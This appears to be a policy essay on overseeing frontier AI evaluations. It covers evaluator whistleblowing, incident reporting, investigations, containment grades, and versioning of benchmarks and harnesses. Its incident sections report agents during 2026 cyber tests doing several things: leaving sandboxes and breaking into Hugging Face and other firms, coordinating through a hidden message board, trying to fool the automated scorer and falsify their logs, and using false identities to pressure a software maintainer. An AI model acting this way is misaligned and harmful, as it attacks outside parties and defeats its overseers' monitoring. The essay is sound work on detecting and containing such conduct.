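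Outsiders can't tell who is right, because nobody outside OpenAI has the authority to examine the evidence. A company may have good legal reasons not to publish evidence about former employees, and it has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets. But a company that wanted to discourage contact with evaluators could give the same explanation. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. If so, evaluators will learn less from them, even if all three dismissals were justified.

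### What a protected channel would need

In an open letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic's arrangement with METR offers a model for such a rule. According to the Journal, Anthropic's employees should share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model architectures. Before speaking, an employee can check a list much more easily than they can judge whether a conversation might later count as a breach of trust.

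A list of exceptions suits everyday cooperation but could keep evidence out of a report of misconduct. If a developer secretly trained a model to fail the hacking test, the proof might be in the training details that the list excludes. The channel therefore needs a recipient outside both the developer and the evaluator, such as the oversight body, with staff and systems that can protect trade secrets. The rules should treat disclosure to that recipient as authorised, but they needn't protect someone who sends the same file to a journalist or a competitor. This limit addresses most of a developer's legitimate worry about leaks.

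The oversight body should also provide the channel for reports. Employees want to keep their reports from their managers, and a company that suspects a leak wants a record of what was disclosed. An encrypted service run by the oversight body would keep reports confidential and store the record with someone other than the developer, so nobody would have to explain a disappearing message.

Employees must be able to report misconduct without asking their employer first. The embedded assessors that OpenAI admitted in November can't yet offer this. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), those from Apollo Research have to involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't pre-approved, so OpenAI would learn who had approached them about misconduct.

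Finally, someone independent must be able to review dismissals. If a developer dismisses an employee within, say, a year of a report or of official contact with an evaluator, it should have to give its reasons in writing and show its evidence to the oversight body in confidence. A developer with proof of a leak could do this quickly. The same rule should cover contractors and the evaluator's own staff, since a temporary worker is as likely as anyone to see a manager delete a run.

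### People outside the scheme

The companies whose networks criminals attack have the weakest position, because they take no part in the scheme and can't see the logs. GSMA's procedure is open to operators, vendors, auditors and laboratories, and none of its example disputes involves the people who make calls over the network. Such outsiders usually have to rely on the courts or a public authority. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

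An evaluation scheme can't award compensation, as a court can, but it can use what outsiders know. A company that a model has broken into can provide evidence that the model succeeds on real networks more often than the test predicted, even though the company can't prove that the evaluator miscounted a run. The regulator should accept such complaints directly, acknowledge them and have the power to order a new test. If the real success rate turned out to be a fifth of the simulated rate instead of a tenth, the 20% threshold would have to fall to 10%, even if the evaluator had scored every run correctly.

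## Security incidents during evaluations

A break-in at a real company needs a faster response than a complaint about a score, which can wait a few weeks. In 2026, models under test broke into outside companies or targeted members of the public in incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. Where the dates are public, the organisations in charge took between three days and about seven months to discover the incidents.

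### Three kinds of incident

A security incident can be a leak, a theft from the developer, or a model acting outside its test environment. Each harms a different party, and a different organisation is best placed to respond first in each case.

| Incident | Main victim | First responder |
|---|---|---|
| Test items or hazardous findings leak | People who rely on the scores, or anyone the finding could harm | The protocol owner |
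| An intruder reaches the developer's model or secrets through the evaluator | The developer | The evaluator, which must alert the developer |
| The tested model acts outside its environment | Outside companies and people | Whoever is running the test |

If the layout of the invented scheme's network leaks, the regulator might require safeguards for a model that has merely memorised the answer, although the leak damages no computer. Only the institute can tell every evaluator to stop using the network. If the leak contains a working attack on real software, the institute should first call the software's maker, who can repair the flaw.

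An intruder might instead steal the evaluator's login to an unreleased model. The developer can cancel the login within minutes, but only after the evaluator reports the theft. In a similar case, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, with the help of information from a data breach at another company, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026). Evaluators also get access to restricted and unreleased models, and they are often much smaller than the developers they test.

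When a model attacks a system outside its test environment, the evaluator can end the run, or the developer can if it is testing in-house. But the victim may never have heard of the test and sees only an attack by an unknown party.

One incident can fall into more than one category. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also downloaded a private dataset belonging to CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark, so both Hugging Face and CyberGym's owner needed a warning.

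### Seven duties

An incident creates a series of duties, the first of which comes before any test begins. The invented scheme could assign them like this:

| Duty | Suggested holder |
|---|---|
| Approve the test environment | An inspector from outside the team that built it |
| Detect an incident | The evaluator, by monitoring runs as they happen |
| Order a stop | The evaluator, the developer or the institute, each acting alone |
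| Notify victims and authorities | The evaluator, within a fixed time |
| Investigate | Investigators appointed by the oversight body |
| Decide whether the result still counts | The institute |
| Allow testing to resume | The oversight body |

Stopping an evaluation should be easy, because an unnecessary stop wastes a few runs, while a missed one can harm people outside the evaluation. Three organisations can therefore each order a stop. Restarting should be harder, and someone who isn't waiting for the results should make the decision. One party should be responsible for notification, so that nobody leaves it to someone else.

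A developer that tests its own model holds nearly all these duties by default, but it still has to decide which employee is responsible for each one.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) contains the main dates:

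| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym, and the on-call team advises that the run needn't stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service. They take it offline. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion. |
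| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the runs, about five and a half hours later. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly. |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and had to investigate without knowing who was responsible. The Record reported that Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but that the models' safety filters blocked some of the work. If a developer's model attacks a company, the developer should therefore also offer that company analysts or a version of the model without those filters.

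Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. The advice of 27 June looks like the most damaging mistake, though that is easier to see now. At the time, staff had evidence of odd behaviour inside OpenAI's own systems but not of an attack on anyone else. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

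In late May, an internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission. But in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the message board existed or that communication between agents mattered. They repaired the flaw they knew about and let testing resume, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

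Reviewing the tasks more thoroughly before approving the test might also have helped. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. They make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI concluded that hard tasks were a significant reason the agents started probing their surroundings. An inspector who looked only at the network would have missed this problem with the tasks, so approving an environment should include checking that each task has an honest solution.

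OpenAI has since said that it will define which behaviours require escalation, which teams must respond, and who may pause activity, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Responsibility for these decisions can evidently be as unclear within a single company as in a scheme with four separate institutions.

### Irregular and its clients

The disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own tests. It began a review of 141,006 runs on 23 July, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). That day it found signs that its model Claude had reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April.

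All three incidents involved test environments belonging to Irregular, a contractor that several developers use. In six runs, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations, including a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic contacted Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July.

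Anthropic told Claude that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The environment did have access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew. Both could have checked the connections beforehand or read the logs more carefully. Anthropic says it will approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but that doesn't settle whose job it was to check the connections.

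In the invented scheme, one named person would test the connections from inside the environment, then sign a list of everything the model can reach. The developer would receive the list before writing its instructions to the model, so it would know if any of them were false. The work would take perhaps an afternoon.

Other clients had the same problem. OpenAI reported that one of its models had exploited a real website during a test at Irregular, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation. Irregular paused those evaluations and began repairs. Meta confirmed that its evaluator had mistakenly given its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness at a company Meta didn't name. Press reports also claim that the model altered the company's internal environment, but Meta hasn't confirmed this, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents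 expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. Meta hasn't released a full report.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges "a few interactions" in which models took offensive actions in the real world, and says the firm has fixed the causes. The Record noted that Irregular still hadn't disclosed the total number of incidents. Only Irregular could give that total, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta can each count only their own incidents. An accreditation body would need the number to decide whether to suspend such a firm. A scheme should require evaluators to report every incident to the oversight body, whichever client's model was involved, and to warn their other clients the same day.

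Anthropic later found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems in January. Nobody noticed until August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic's search covered roughly 481 million transcripts.

Spot checks would probably have missed all of these incidents. The six runs that Anthropic found in July were about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of seeing any of the six. Software therefore has to scan every run, with people reading the ones it flags.

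### UK AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access to measure what they could do with the resources of a human attacker, and it had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

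Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it. UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour ended all the runs and isolated the machines. UK AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, before publishing its account. The two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify affected users.

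This was the fastest response of the three, but it depended on general security monitoring that wasn't designed to watch the evaluation. UK AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. Approval of an environment should therefore expire when a much more capable model arrives.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose two actions came from the same run. If each Mythos 5 run carried an independent 21% risk, a ten-run test like the hypothetical one would have about a 90% chance of at least one such incident. The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online, but an evaluator who repeated the test under the same conditions should still expect incidents.

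### How serious, and how soon to report it

An evaluation scheme needs criteria for deciding which incidents go to whom. If it treats every odd network request like the breach of Hugging Face, its staff will soon stop reading the alerts. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed eight such criteria from AI law and from rules in fields such as public health and finance, then tried them on ten incidents.

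The procedure first removes incidents that AI didn't cause or that existing law excludes. Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control each trigger escalation at once, even if nobody has found any harm. For other incidents, the criteria are whether several share a cause, how severe the harm is on a five-level scale, whether it crosses borders, whether it is irreversible, and whether a near miss has revealed a wider weakness. The possible outcomes are escalating the incident internationally, sending an alert or discarding the incident.

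Five of the ten incidents were escalated, two led to an alert and three were discarded. One of the discarded incidents was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which suggests that the criteria can still miss things a government would want to know. Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria, so the exercise is better evidence of where such rules fail than of how consistently other people would apply them.

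They mainly criticize existing rules for triggers that require confirmed harm. California's SB-53 sets thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident also requires harm in nearly all cases. None of the publicly described evaluation incidents of 2026 comes close to the Californian thresholds. SB-53 does have one trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm, which covers models that use deceptive techniques against their developer to subvert controls. The Hugging Face agents' attempts to falsify their own records might fit it.

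Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, the Hugging Face breach would probably count as a loss of control and be escalated immediately. UK AISI's incident would warrant at least an alert as a near miss. The incidents at Irregular look minor individually, but they share a cause, so they would be grouped and assessed as a whole. The EU's rules for digital resilience in finance already require banks to combine related incidents this way.

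Deadlines are harder to set, because most of the delay in 2026 came before anyone knew there was something to report.

| Incident | First action against outsiders | The tester found out | Time to find out | Time from then to telling victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | Same day |
| Anthropic's first three | April (earliest) | 24 July | About 3 months | 3 days |
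| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | About 7 months | Not public |
| UK AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | Not public |

The EU's data protection law gives organisations 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to tell the authorities. OpenAI would have met a similar deadline for telling Hugging Face with days to spare, although the attack had finished a week earlier. A deadline that starts only when a company is certain also gives it a reason to investigate slowly. It would be better for the deadline to run from the first credible sign that a model has left its environment, and to set a separate deadline for scanning the logs after each run.

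The invented scheme could use three levels:

| Level | Example | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | A model tries to leave its environment and fails, or gets into an internal system | Oversight body within three days |
| Contained breach | A model reaches an outside system, or secret test items leak | Stop at once; victim within 24 hours; oversight body within 24 hours |
| Uncontrolled breach | An attack is still spreading, or someone has stolen a model's weights | Stop at once; victim, oversight body and national cyber authority within an hour |

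The exact hours are a matter of judgement, though UK AISI's experience shows that an hour is enough to stop a test. The lowest level of the scale matters most. OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have counted as a near miss, and an outside body would have heard about it by 30 June, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face. It is impossible to know whether that body would have ordered a stop, but it would at least have had no results to wait for.

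Too many near-miss reports could overwhelm a small oversight body, and companies may fear that regulators or rivals will use the reports against them. Aviation investigators address this fear by examining near misses without assigning blame. An AI scheme could similarly promise not to penalise an evaluator for a near miss that it reports on time.

### Who should investigate

The developer has to investigate first because it has the logs, knows its systems and can start within minutes. OpenAI needed a day to match credentials on its own systems with those missing from Hugging Face, and Anthropic needed about a day to find three incidents in 141,006 runs. No outside body could have worked that quickly without preparation.

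Outsiders have less reason to trust the conclusions, especially about the company's own decisions. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine how its agents had behaved. In six days on OpenAI's premises, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

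OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mostly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. An evaluator who accepted OpenAI's account might only keep the answers off the internet, which wouldn't remove the incentive to attack the scorer.

The two accounts also differ on whether tampering altered the evidence. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. They may be describing different records, but a scheme that relies on logs to settle disputes should store a copy that the model can't alter.

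OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts the three investigators read dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) described the scope as 7 to 13 July only. The investigation excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's response and its planned repairs. As a result, no outsider in this investigation examined why staff had let the run continue on 27 June.

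OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for the work. They also disclose that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. These disclosures make their findings easier to trust, but they also show how much an investigator gives up when the subject can decline to invite them again.

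A commenter on the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation under such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access and editorial freedom like those of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested that the law should require this after sufficiently severe incidents. The criticism of the terms seems fair, but if METR had refused them, the public would have had only OpenAI's account. OpenAI also widened access over time. It had planned for two days on site but invited the investigators back twice, the second time to give them a more complete set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps.

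The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to determine what the agents did and under which conditions, and whether the cause lies in particular training runs that the developer's planned repairs would fix. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

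Anthropic's experience shows why the later work matters. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits its developer's intentions). In a later assessment, it wrote that its auditing before release had given no warning of "misalignment of this severity". Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the less flattering view, but readers who had only the July account would have put more of the blame on a badly configured network.

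An incident response can be both fast and credible if the developer and the investigators do different jobs. The developer would stop the model, preserve the logs and help the victims. Investigators appointed by the oversight body would arrive within a few days, publish the basic facts within a few weeks and then look for the cause. The oversight body would set the scope of the investigation, which would include the developer's own decisions. The developer could redact only listed categories of information, such as model architecture and victims' data.

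Shortages of money and staff would limit this arrangement. Anthropic and UK AISI both also planned to ask METR for a review, so most of the field's serious incidents may end up being investigated by one non-profit that evaluates the same developers' models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan of California's State Assembly says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that some evaluators already feel they have to be careful if they want companies to let them back in. Companies and governments could pay into a common fund for investigations, as Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes for evaluations in general.

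### Whether the result still counts

Suppose the model in the invented scheme completes three of ten runs, and the logs show that in one of them it left the simulation and broke into a real company. The institute has to use a scoring rule written beforehand to decide whether that run counts. It should also check the other nine for shared information, because agents in the Hugging Face incident shared what they had learned, and runs that influence one another aren't independent evidence.

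If a model escapes during a test, the regulator should keep temporary safeguards in force until the evaluator has repeated the test. Otherwise, the developer could benefit from the escape by arguing that it invalidates the whole test, so the model has no score and needs no extra safeguards.

A break-in is stronger evidence of a model's abilities when the victim was well protected. The Claude models used basic techniques against poorly protected systems, which is weak evidence that they could defeat a well-defended network. An escape through previously unknown flaws, as happened at OpenAI, is much stronger evidence, and a regulator could reasonably act on it without waiting for an evaluation score.

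The test may also need repair. If all 198 unsolved tasks in ExploitGym are impossible, a perfect model would score only 78%, and a model that solved half of all the tasks would have solved 64% of the possible ones. Removing the impossible tasks would change every score and make the test safer to run.

### Who lifted the halts

After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym altogether. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models involved, though on 29 July it found another version still in use. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model responsible. It decides whether to restart each type of work separately, subject to restrictions and monitoring. It later paused some of its other training for two weeks.

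Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had resumed the outside tests with new safeguards, according to Reuters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that most of the training had resumed, except in some high-risk environments that still needed a manual review or better monitoring software.

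OpenAI and Anthropic each lifted their own halts. Anthropic restarted outside testing while METR's independent review was still being planned. Its new safeguards may well be good enough, but nobody outside the company had to agree that they were. OpenAI's decision to resume on 7 July shows the risk of this arrangement, because the people who approved it didn't yet understand what had gone wrong.

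If an oversight body makes the decision, a halt could last several weeks, and some developers under commercial pressure would release their models without the safety tests meant to find dangerous abilities. A scheme can prevent this by barring developers from releasing a model while a test it needs is suspended. The oversight body would then have to decide within a fixed time, and could allow low-risk tests to continue in the meantime.

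### How much access evaluators should have

The incidents have made an old disagreement about evaluators' access to models more urgent. Evaluators want deeper access because they can miss dangerous abilities without it. Developers worry that each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. Jefferson Public Radio describes an open letter in which AI researchers and evaluators ask companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff. The Frontier Model Forum recommends providing only the minimum information necessary, and only to assessors who have first shown that they can protect it.

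*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading access so that both sides can at least describe their disagreement.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send queries and read outputs | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | See some internal values, such as the probabilities of possible outputs | Substantial | Large gains in capability |
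| AL3 | See all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step-changes in capability, or when release depends on the result |

Deeper access makes an evaluator less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also reveals more about the model's design and the weak points of its safeguards. An evaluator who works for several developers could accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think developers can probably manage the risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and rooms where visitors read documents on site.

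The levels in their January paper measure what the evaluator can learn about the model. In the incidents that followed, the danger came from what the model could reach. Even the simplest form of access in their scheme can include a model with its safety filters switched off, and UK AISI's agents needed only that and an internet connection. A test at AL1 could therefore put outsiders at more risk than an AL3 study of a model on an isolated machine.

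A scheme needs a separate grade for containment. The lowest grade would cover tests with no outside connection, the next would allow a short list of approved sites, and the highest would allow open internet access while someone able to stop the run watches it live. The evaluator would have to justify each step up. UK AISI now takes this approach to internet access and says it will no longer grant it by default.

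Tighter containment makes a test less realistic. A model tested without internet access may score lower than it would if used by a criminal who has it. If the regulator had derived its 20% threshold from tests with open access, the same figure would be too lenient for tests without it. Leaving the developer's safeguards on would also make testing safer, and OpenAI found that its production setup could cut its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But criminals may get around those safeguards, so a test with them on would not measure the model's full ability.

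Strict security requirements could also exclude universities and small non-profits, which can't afford secure facilities. Developers might then rely on the same few contractors, and one badly configured environment could again affect several developers. A public body could avoid this by running a secure facility that evaluators visit with their own tests. The developer could run the facility instead, but it could then watch the evaluators work and end their access when it chose.

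## Version control of protocols, models and results

Many changes, such as removing internet access, can make a model's old and new scores hard to compare. A result depends on at least four things that change separately: the protocol with its test items, the harness, the model with its safeguards and settings, and the threshold in force. Whenever one changes, someone has to decide whether the old result still holds.

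In the invented scheme, the institute might repair the simulated network in the same month that the evaluator upgrades its harness, the developer loosens a filter and the regulator lowers the threshold from 20% to 10%.

### What a report should record

For the model that completed three of its ten runs, the record could look like this:

| Entry | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Edition 2, network 4, ten runs of two hours, a run counts only if the model opens the database | Institute |
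| Harness | Standard harness 1.3, 10 million tokens per run, no internet access | Evaluator |
| Model | Build of 4 May, highest reasoning setting, cyberattack filters off | Developer |
| Threshold | 20%, estimate rule, in force since 1 January | Regulator |
| Result | 3 of 10 runs, 95% interval 11–60%, tested on 11 May | Evaluator |
| Status | Threshold crossed, result valid | Institute |

The institute is the natural body to collect the entries and publish them in a register, since it already deals with every evaluator.

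The record gives the result as a count because a bare percentage is harder to reuse. If the regulator lowers the threshold or adopts the upper-bound rule, anyone can apply the new rule to "3 of 10" and see whether the determination changes, without running the model again.

The model's entry is the hardest to check, because the product name can stay the same after an update. The developer could supply a hash of the weights, which is a short code computed from the weights file. The code changes if anything in the file changes, and it identifies the weights without revealing them. Filters and standing instructions are not part of that file, so they need their own entries.

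Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* is a good example of how much detail to include. It gives the full prompt, the limit of 1,000,000 tokens per problem, the point at which the model has to answer (660,000 tokens) and the versions of eight code libraries. Library versions are worth recording because the software environment can affect results. In the original SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, some tests could fail just because of the operating system or Python version. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle benchmarks for AI, creates a configuration for each model with its name, reasoning levels and token limits, and publishes the outputs of its public tests.

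### METR's two revisions

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows unusually clearly how a new protocol affects old scores, because it gives estimates from before and after the change. METR added 73 tasks to its original suite of 170, removed 15 and altered 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

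| Model | Time horizon, old suite | Time horizon, new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |

If a regulator had set a threshold at three hours, GPT-5 would have crossed it in January 2026 without any change to the model. The new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals, but those were very wide. The old interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to about 21 hours.

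METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so what it measures has also changed slightly. Scores rose for recent models and fell for the GPT-4 versions, so no single conversion factor could turn old scores into new ones. The estimated doubling time for time horizons since 2023 also fell, from 165 days on the old suite to 131 days on the new one.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, the oldest would have needed a substantially different harness, and others were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. Once a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can't put its old score on the new scale.

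In March, METR corrected the calculation itself. It estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is 50%. METR's software had been fitting h and β with a penalty proportional to β², which favoured small values of β and made every curve too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the shorter tasks, so a curve that is too shallow reaches 50% at too large a value of t. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

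The same analysis also covered other reasonable choices. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the whole suite but only 7 hours 11 minutes without the public tasks. Nearly all of that gap came from a few public tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR found the high scores plausible because the model is generally good at that kind of task.

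In another trial, METR replaced every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success. The model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better, because the curve could drop more steeply. A developer could therefore bring its model's time horizon below a threshold by fixing silly mistakes on easy tasks. A scheme that used this measure would have to give version numbers to both the tasks and the analysis code.

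METR concludes that reasonable choices mostly give results within its confidence intervals and that the selection of tasks matters more than the curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has a dated changelog and still offers the 2025 version beside the current one, so readers can follow what METR did.

### Faulty test items

Epoch AI used AI to help review FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark whose funding caused a dispute in 2025. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released the second version on 12 June, having corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

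In Tier 4, the hardest part, the errors affected 19 of 50 problems. If they caused the scorer to reject the right answer on all 19, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the old version. A rule that cleared models scoring below 70% would then have cleared every possible model.

Buyers who only wanted to know which model was best were affected much less. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar. The seven models for which METR lists both estimates also kept the same order after its revision. A faulty test can make an absolute threshold useless but still rank models correctly, so regulators have more reason than buyers to insist on corrections.

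SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems. Each gives the model a bug report from an open-source project, and hidden tests check the model's fix. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the bug report did not mention.

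That comes to about 82 faulty problems. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the apparent slowdown in progress may have come largely from the test. But OpenAI audited only problems its model tended to fail, so it could find tests that reject good solutions but would have missed most of those that accept bad ones. The 59.4% also can't be applied to the other 362 problems.

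OpenAI found a second fault, which had developed without anyone editing the benchmark. The problems and their solutions were public, and all the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. By 2026, scores on the same 500 problems partly measured how much of the benchmark had been in a model's training data.

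OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which it later audited too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a partly automated review found faults in 27.4% of the 731 public tasks, and human engineers found them in 34.1%. OpenAI put the figure at about 30% and retracted its recommendation. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed at least roughly a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete repairs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

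A contributor to the LessWrong thread *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* audited the entire set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. He reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. A scheme could require the protocol's owner to answer such reports within a fixed time and mark the affected scores while it investigates.

### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

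The two headline runs also used different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the difference between the headline scores. With reasoning off, Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter. The 99.9% adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

Five weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI criticised the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

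OpenAI has a point, since its own products use these settings, but it also had an obvious interest in the higher figure. ARC Prize had kept its harness generic to make comparisons fair. It now runs both harnesses itself and labels the results. This seems better than choosing one, since comparing models and finding a model's limits require different setups.

Labels help only if people copy them along with the score. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should have been compared with Astra's 62.7%.

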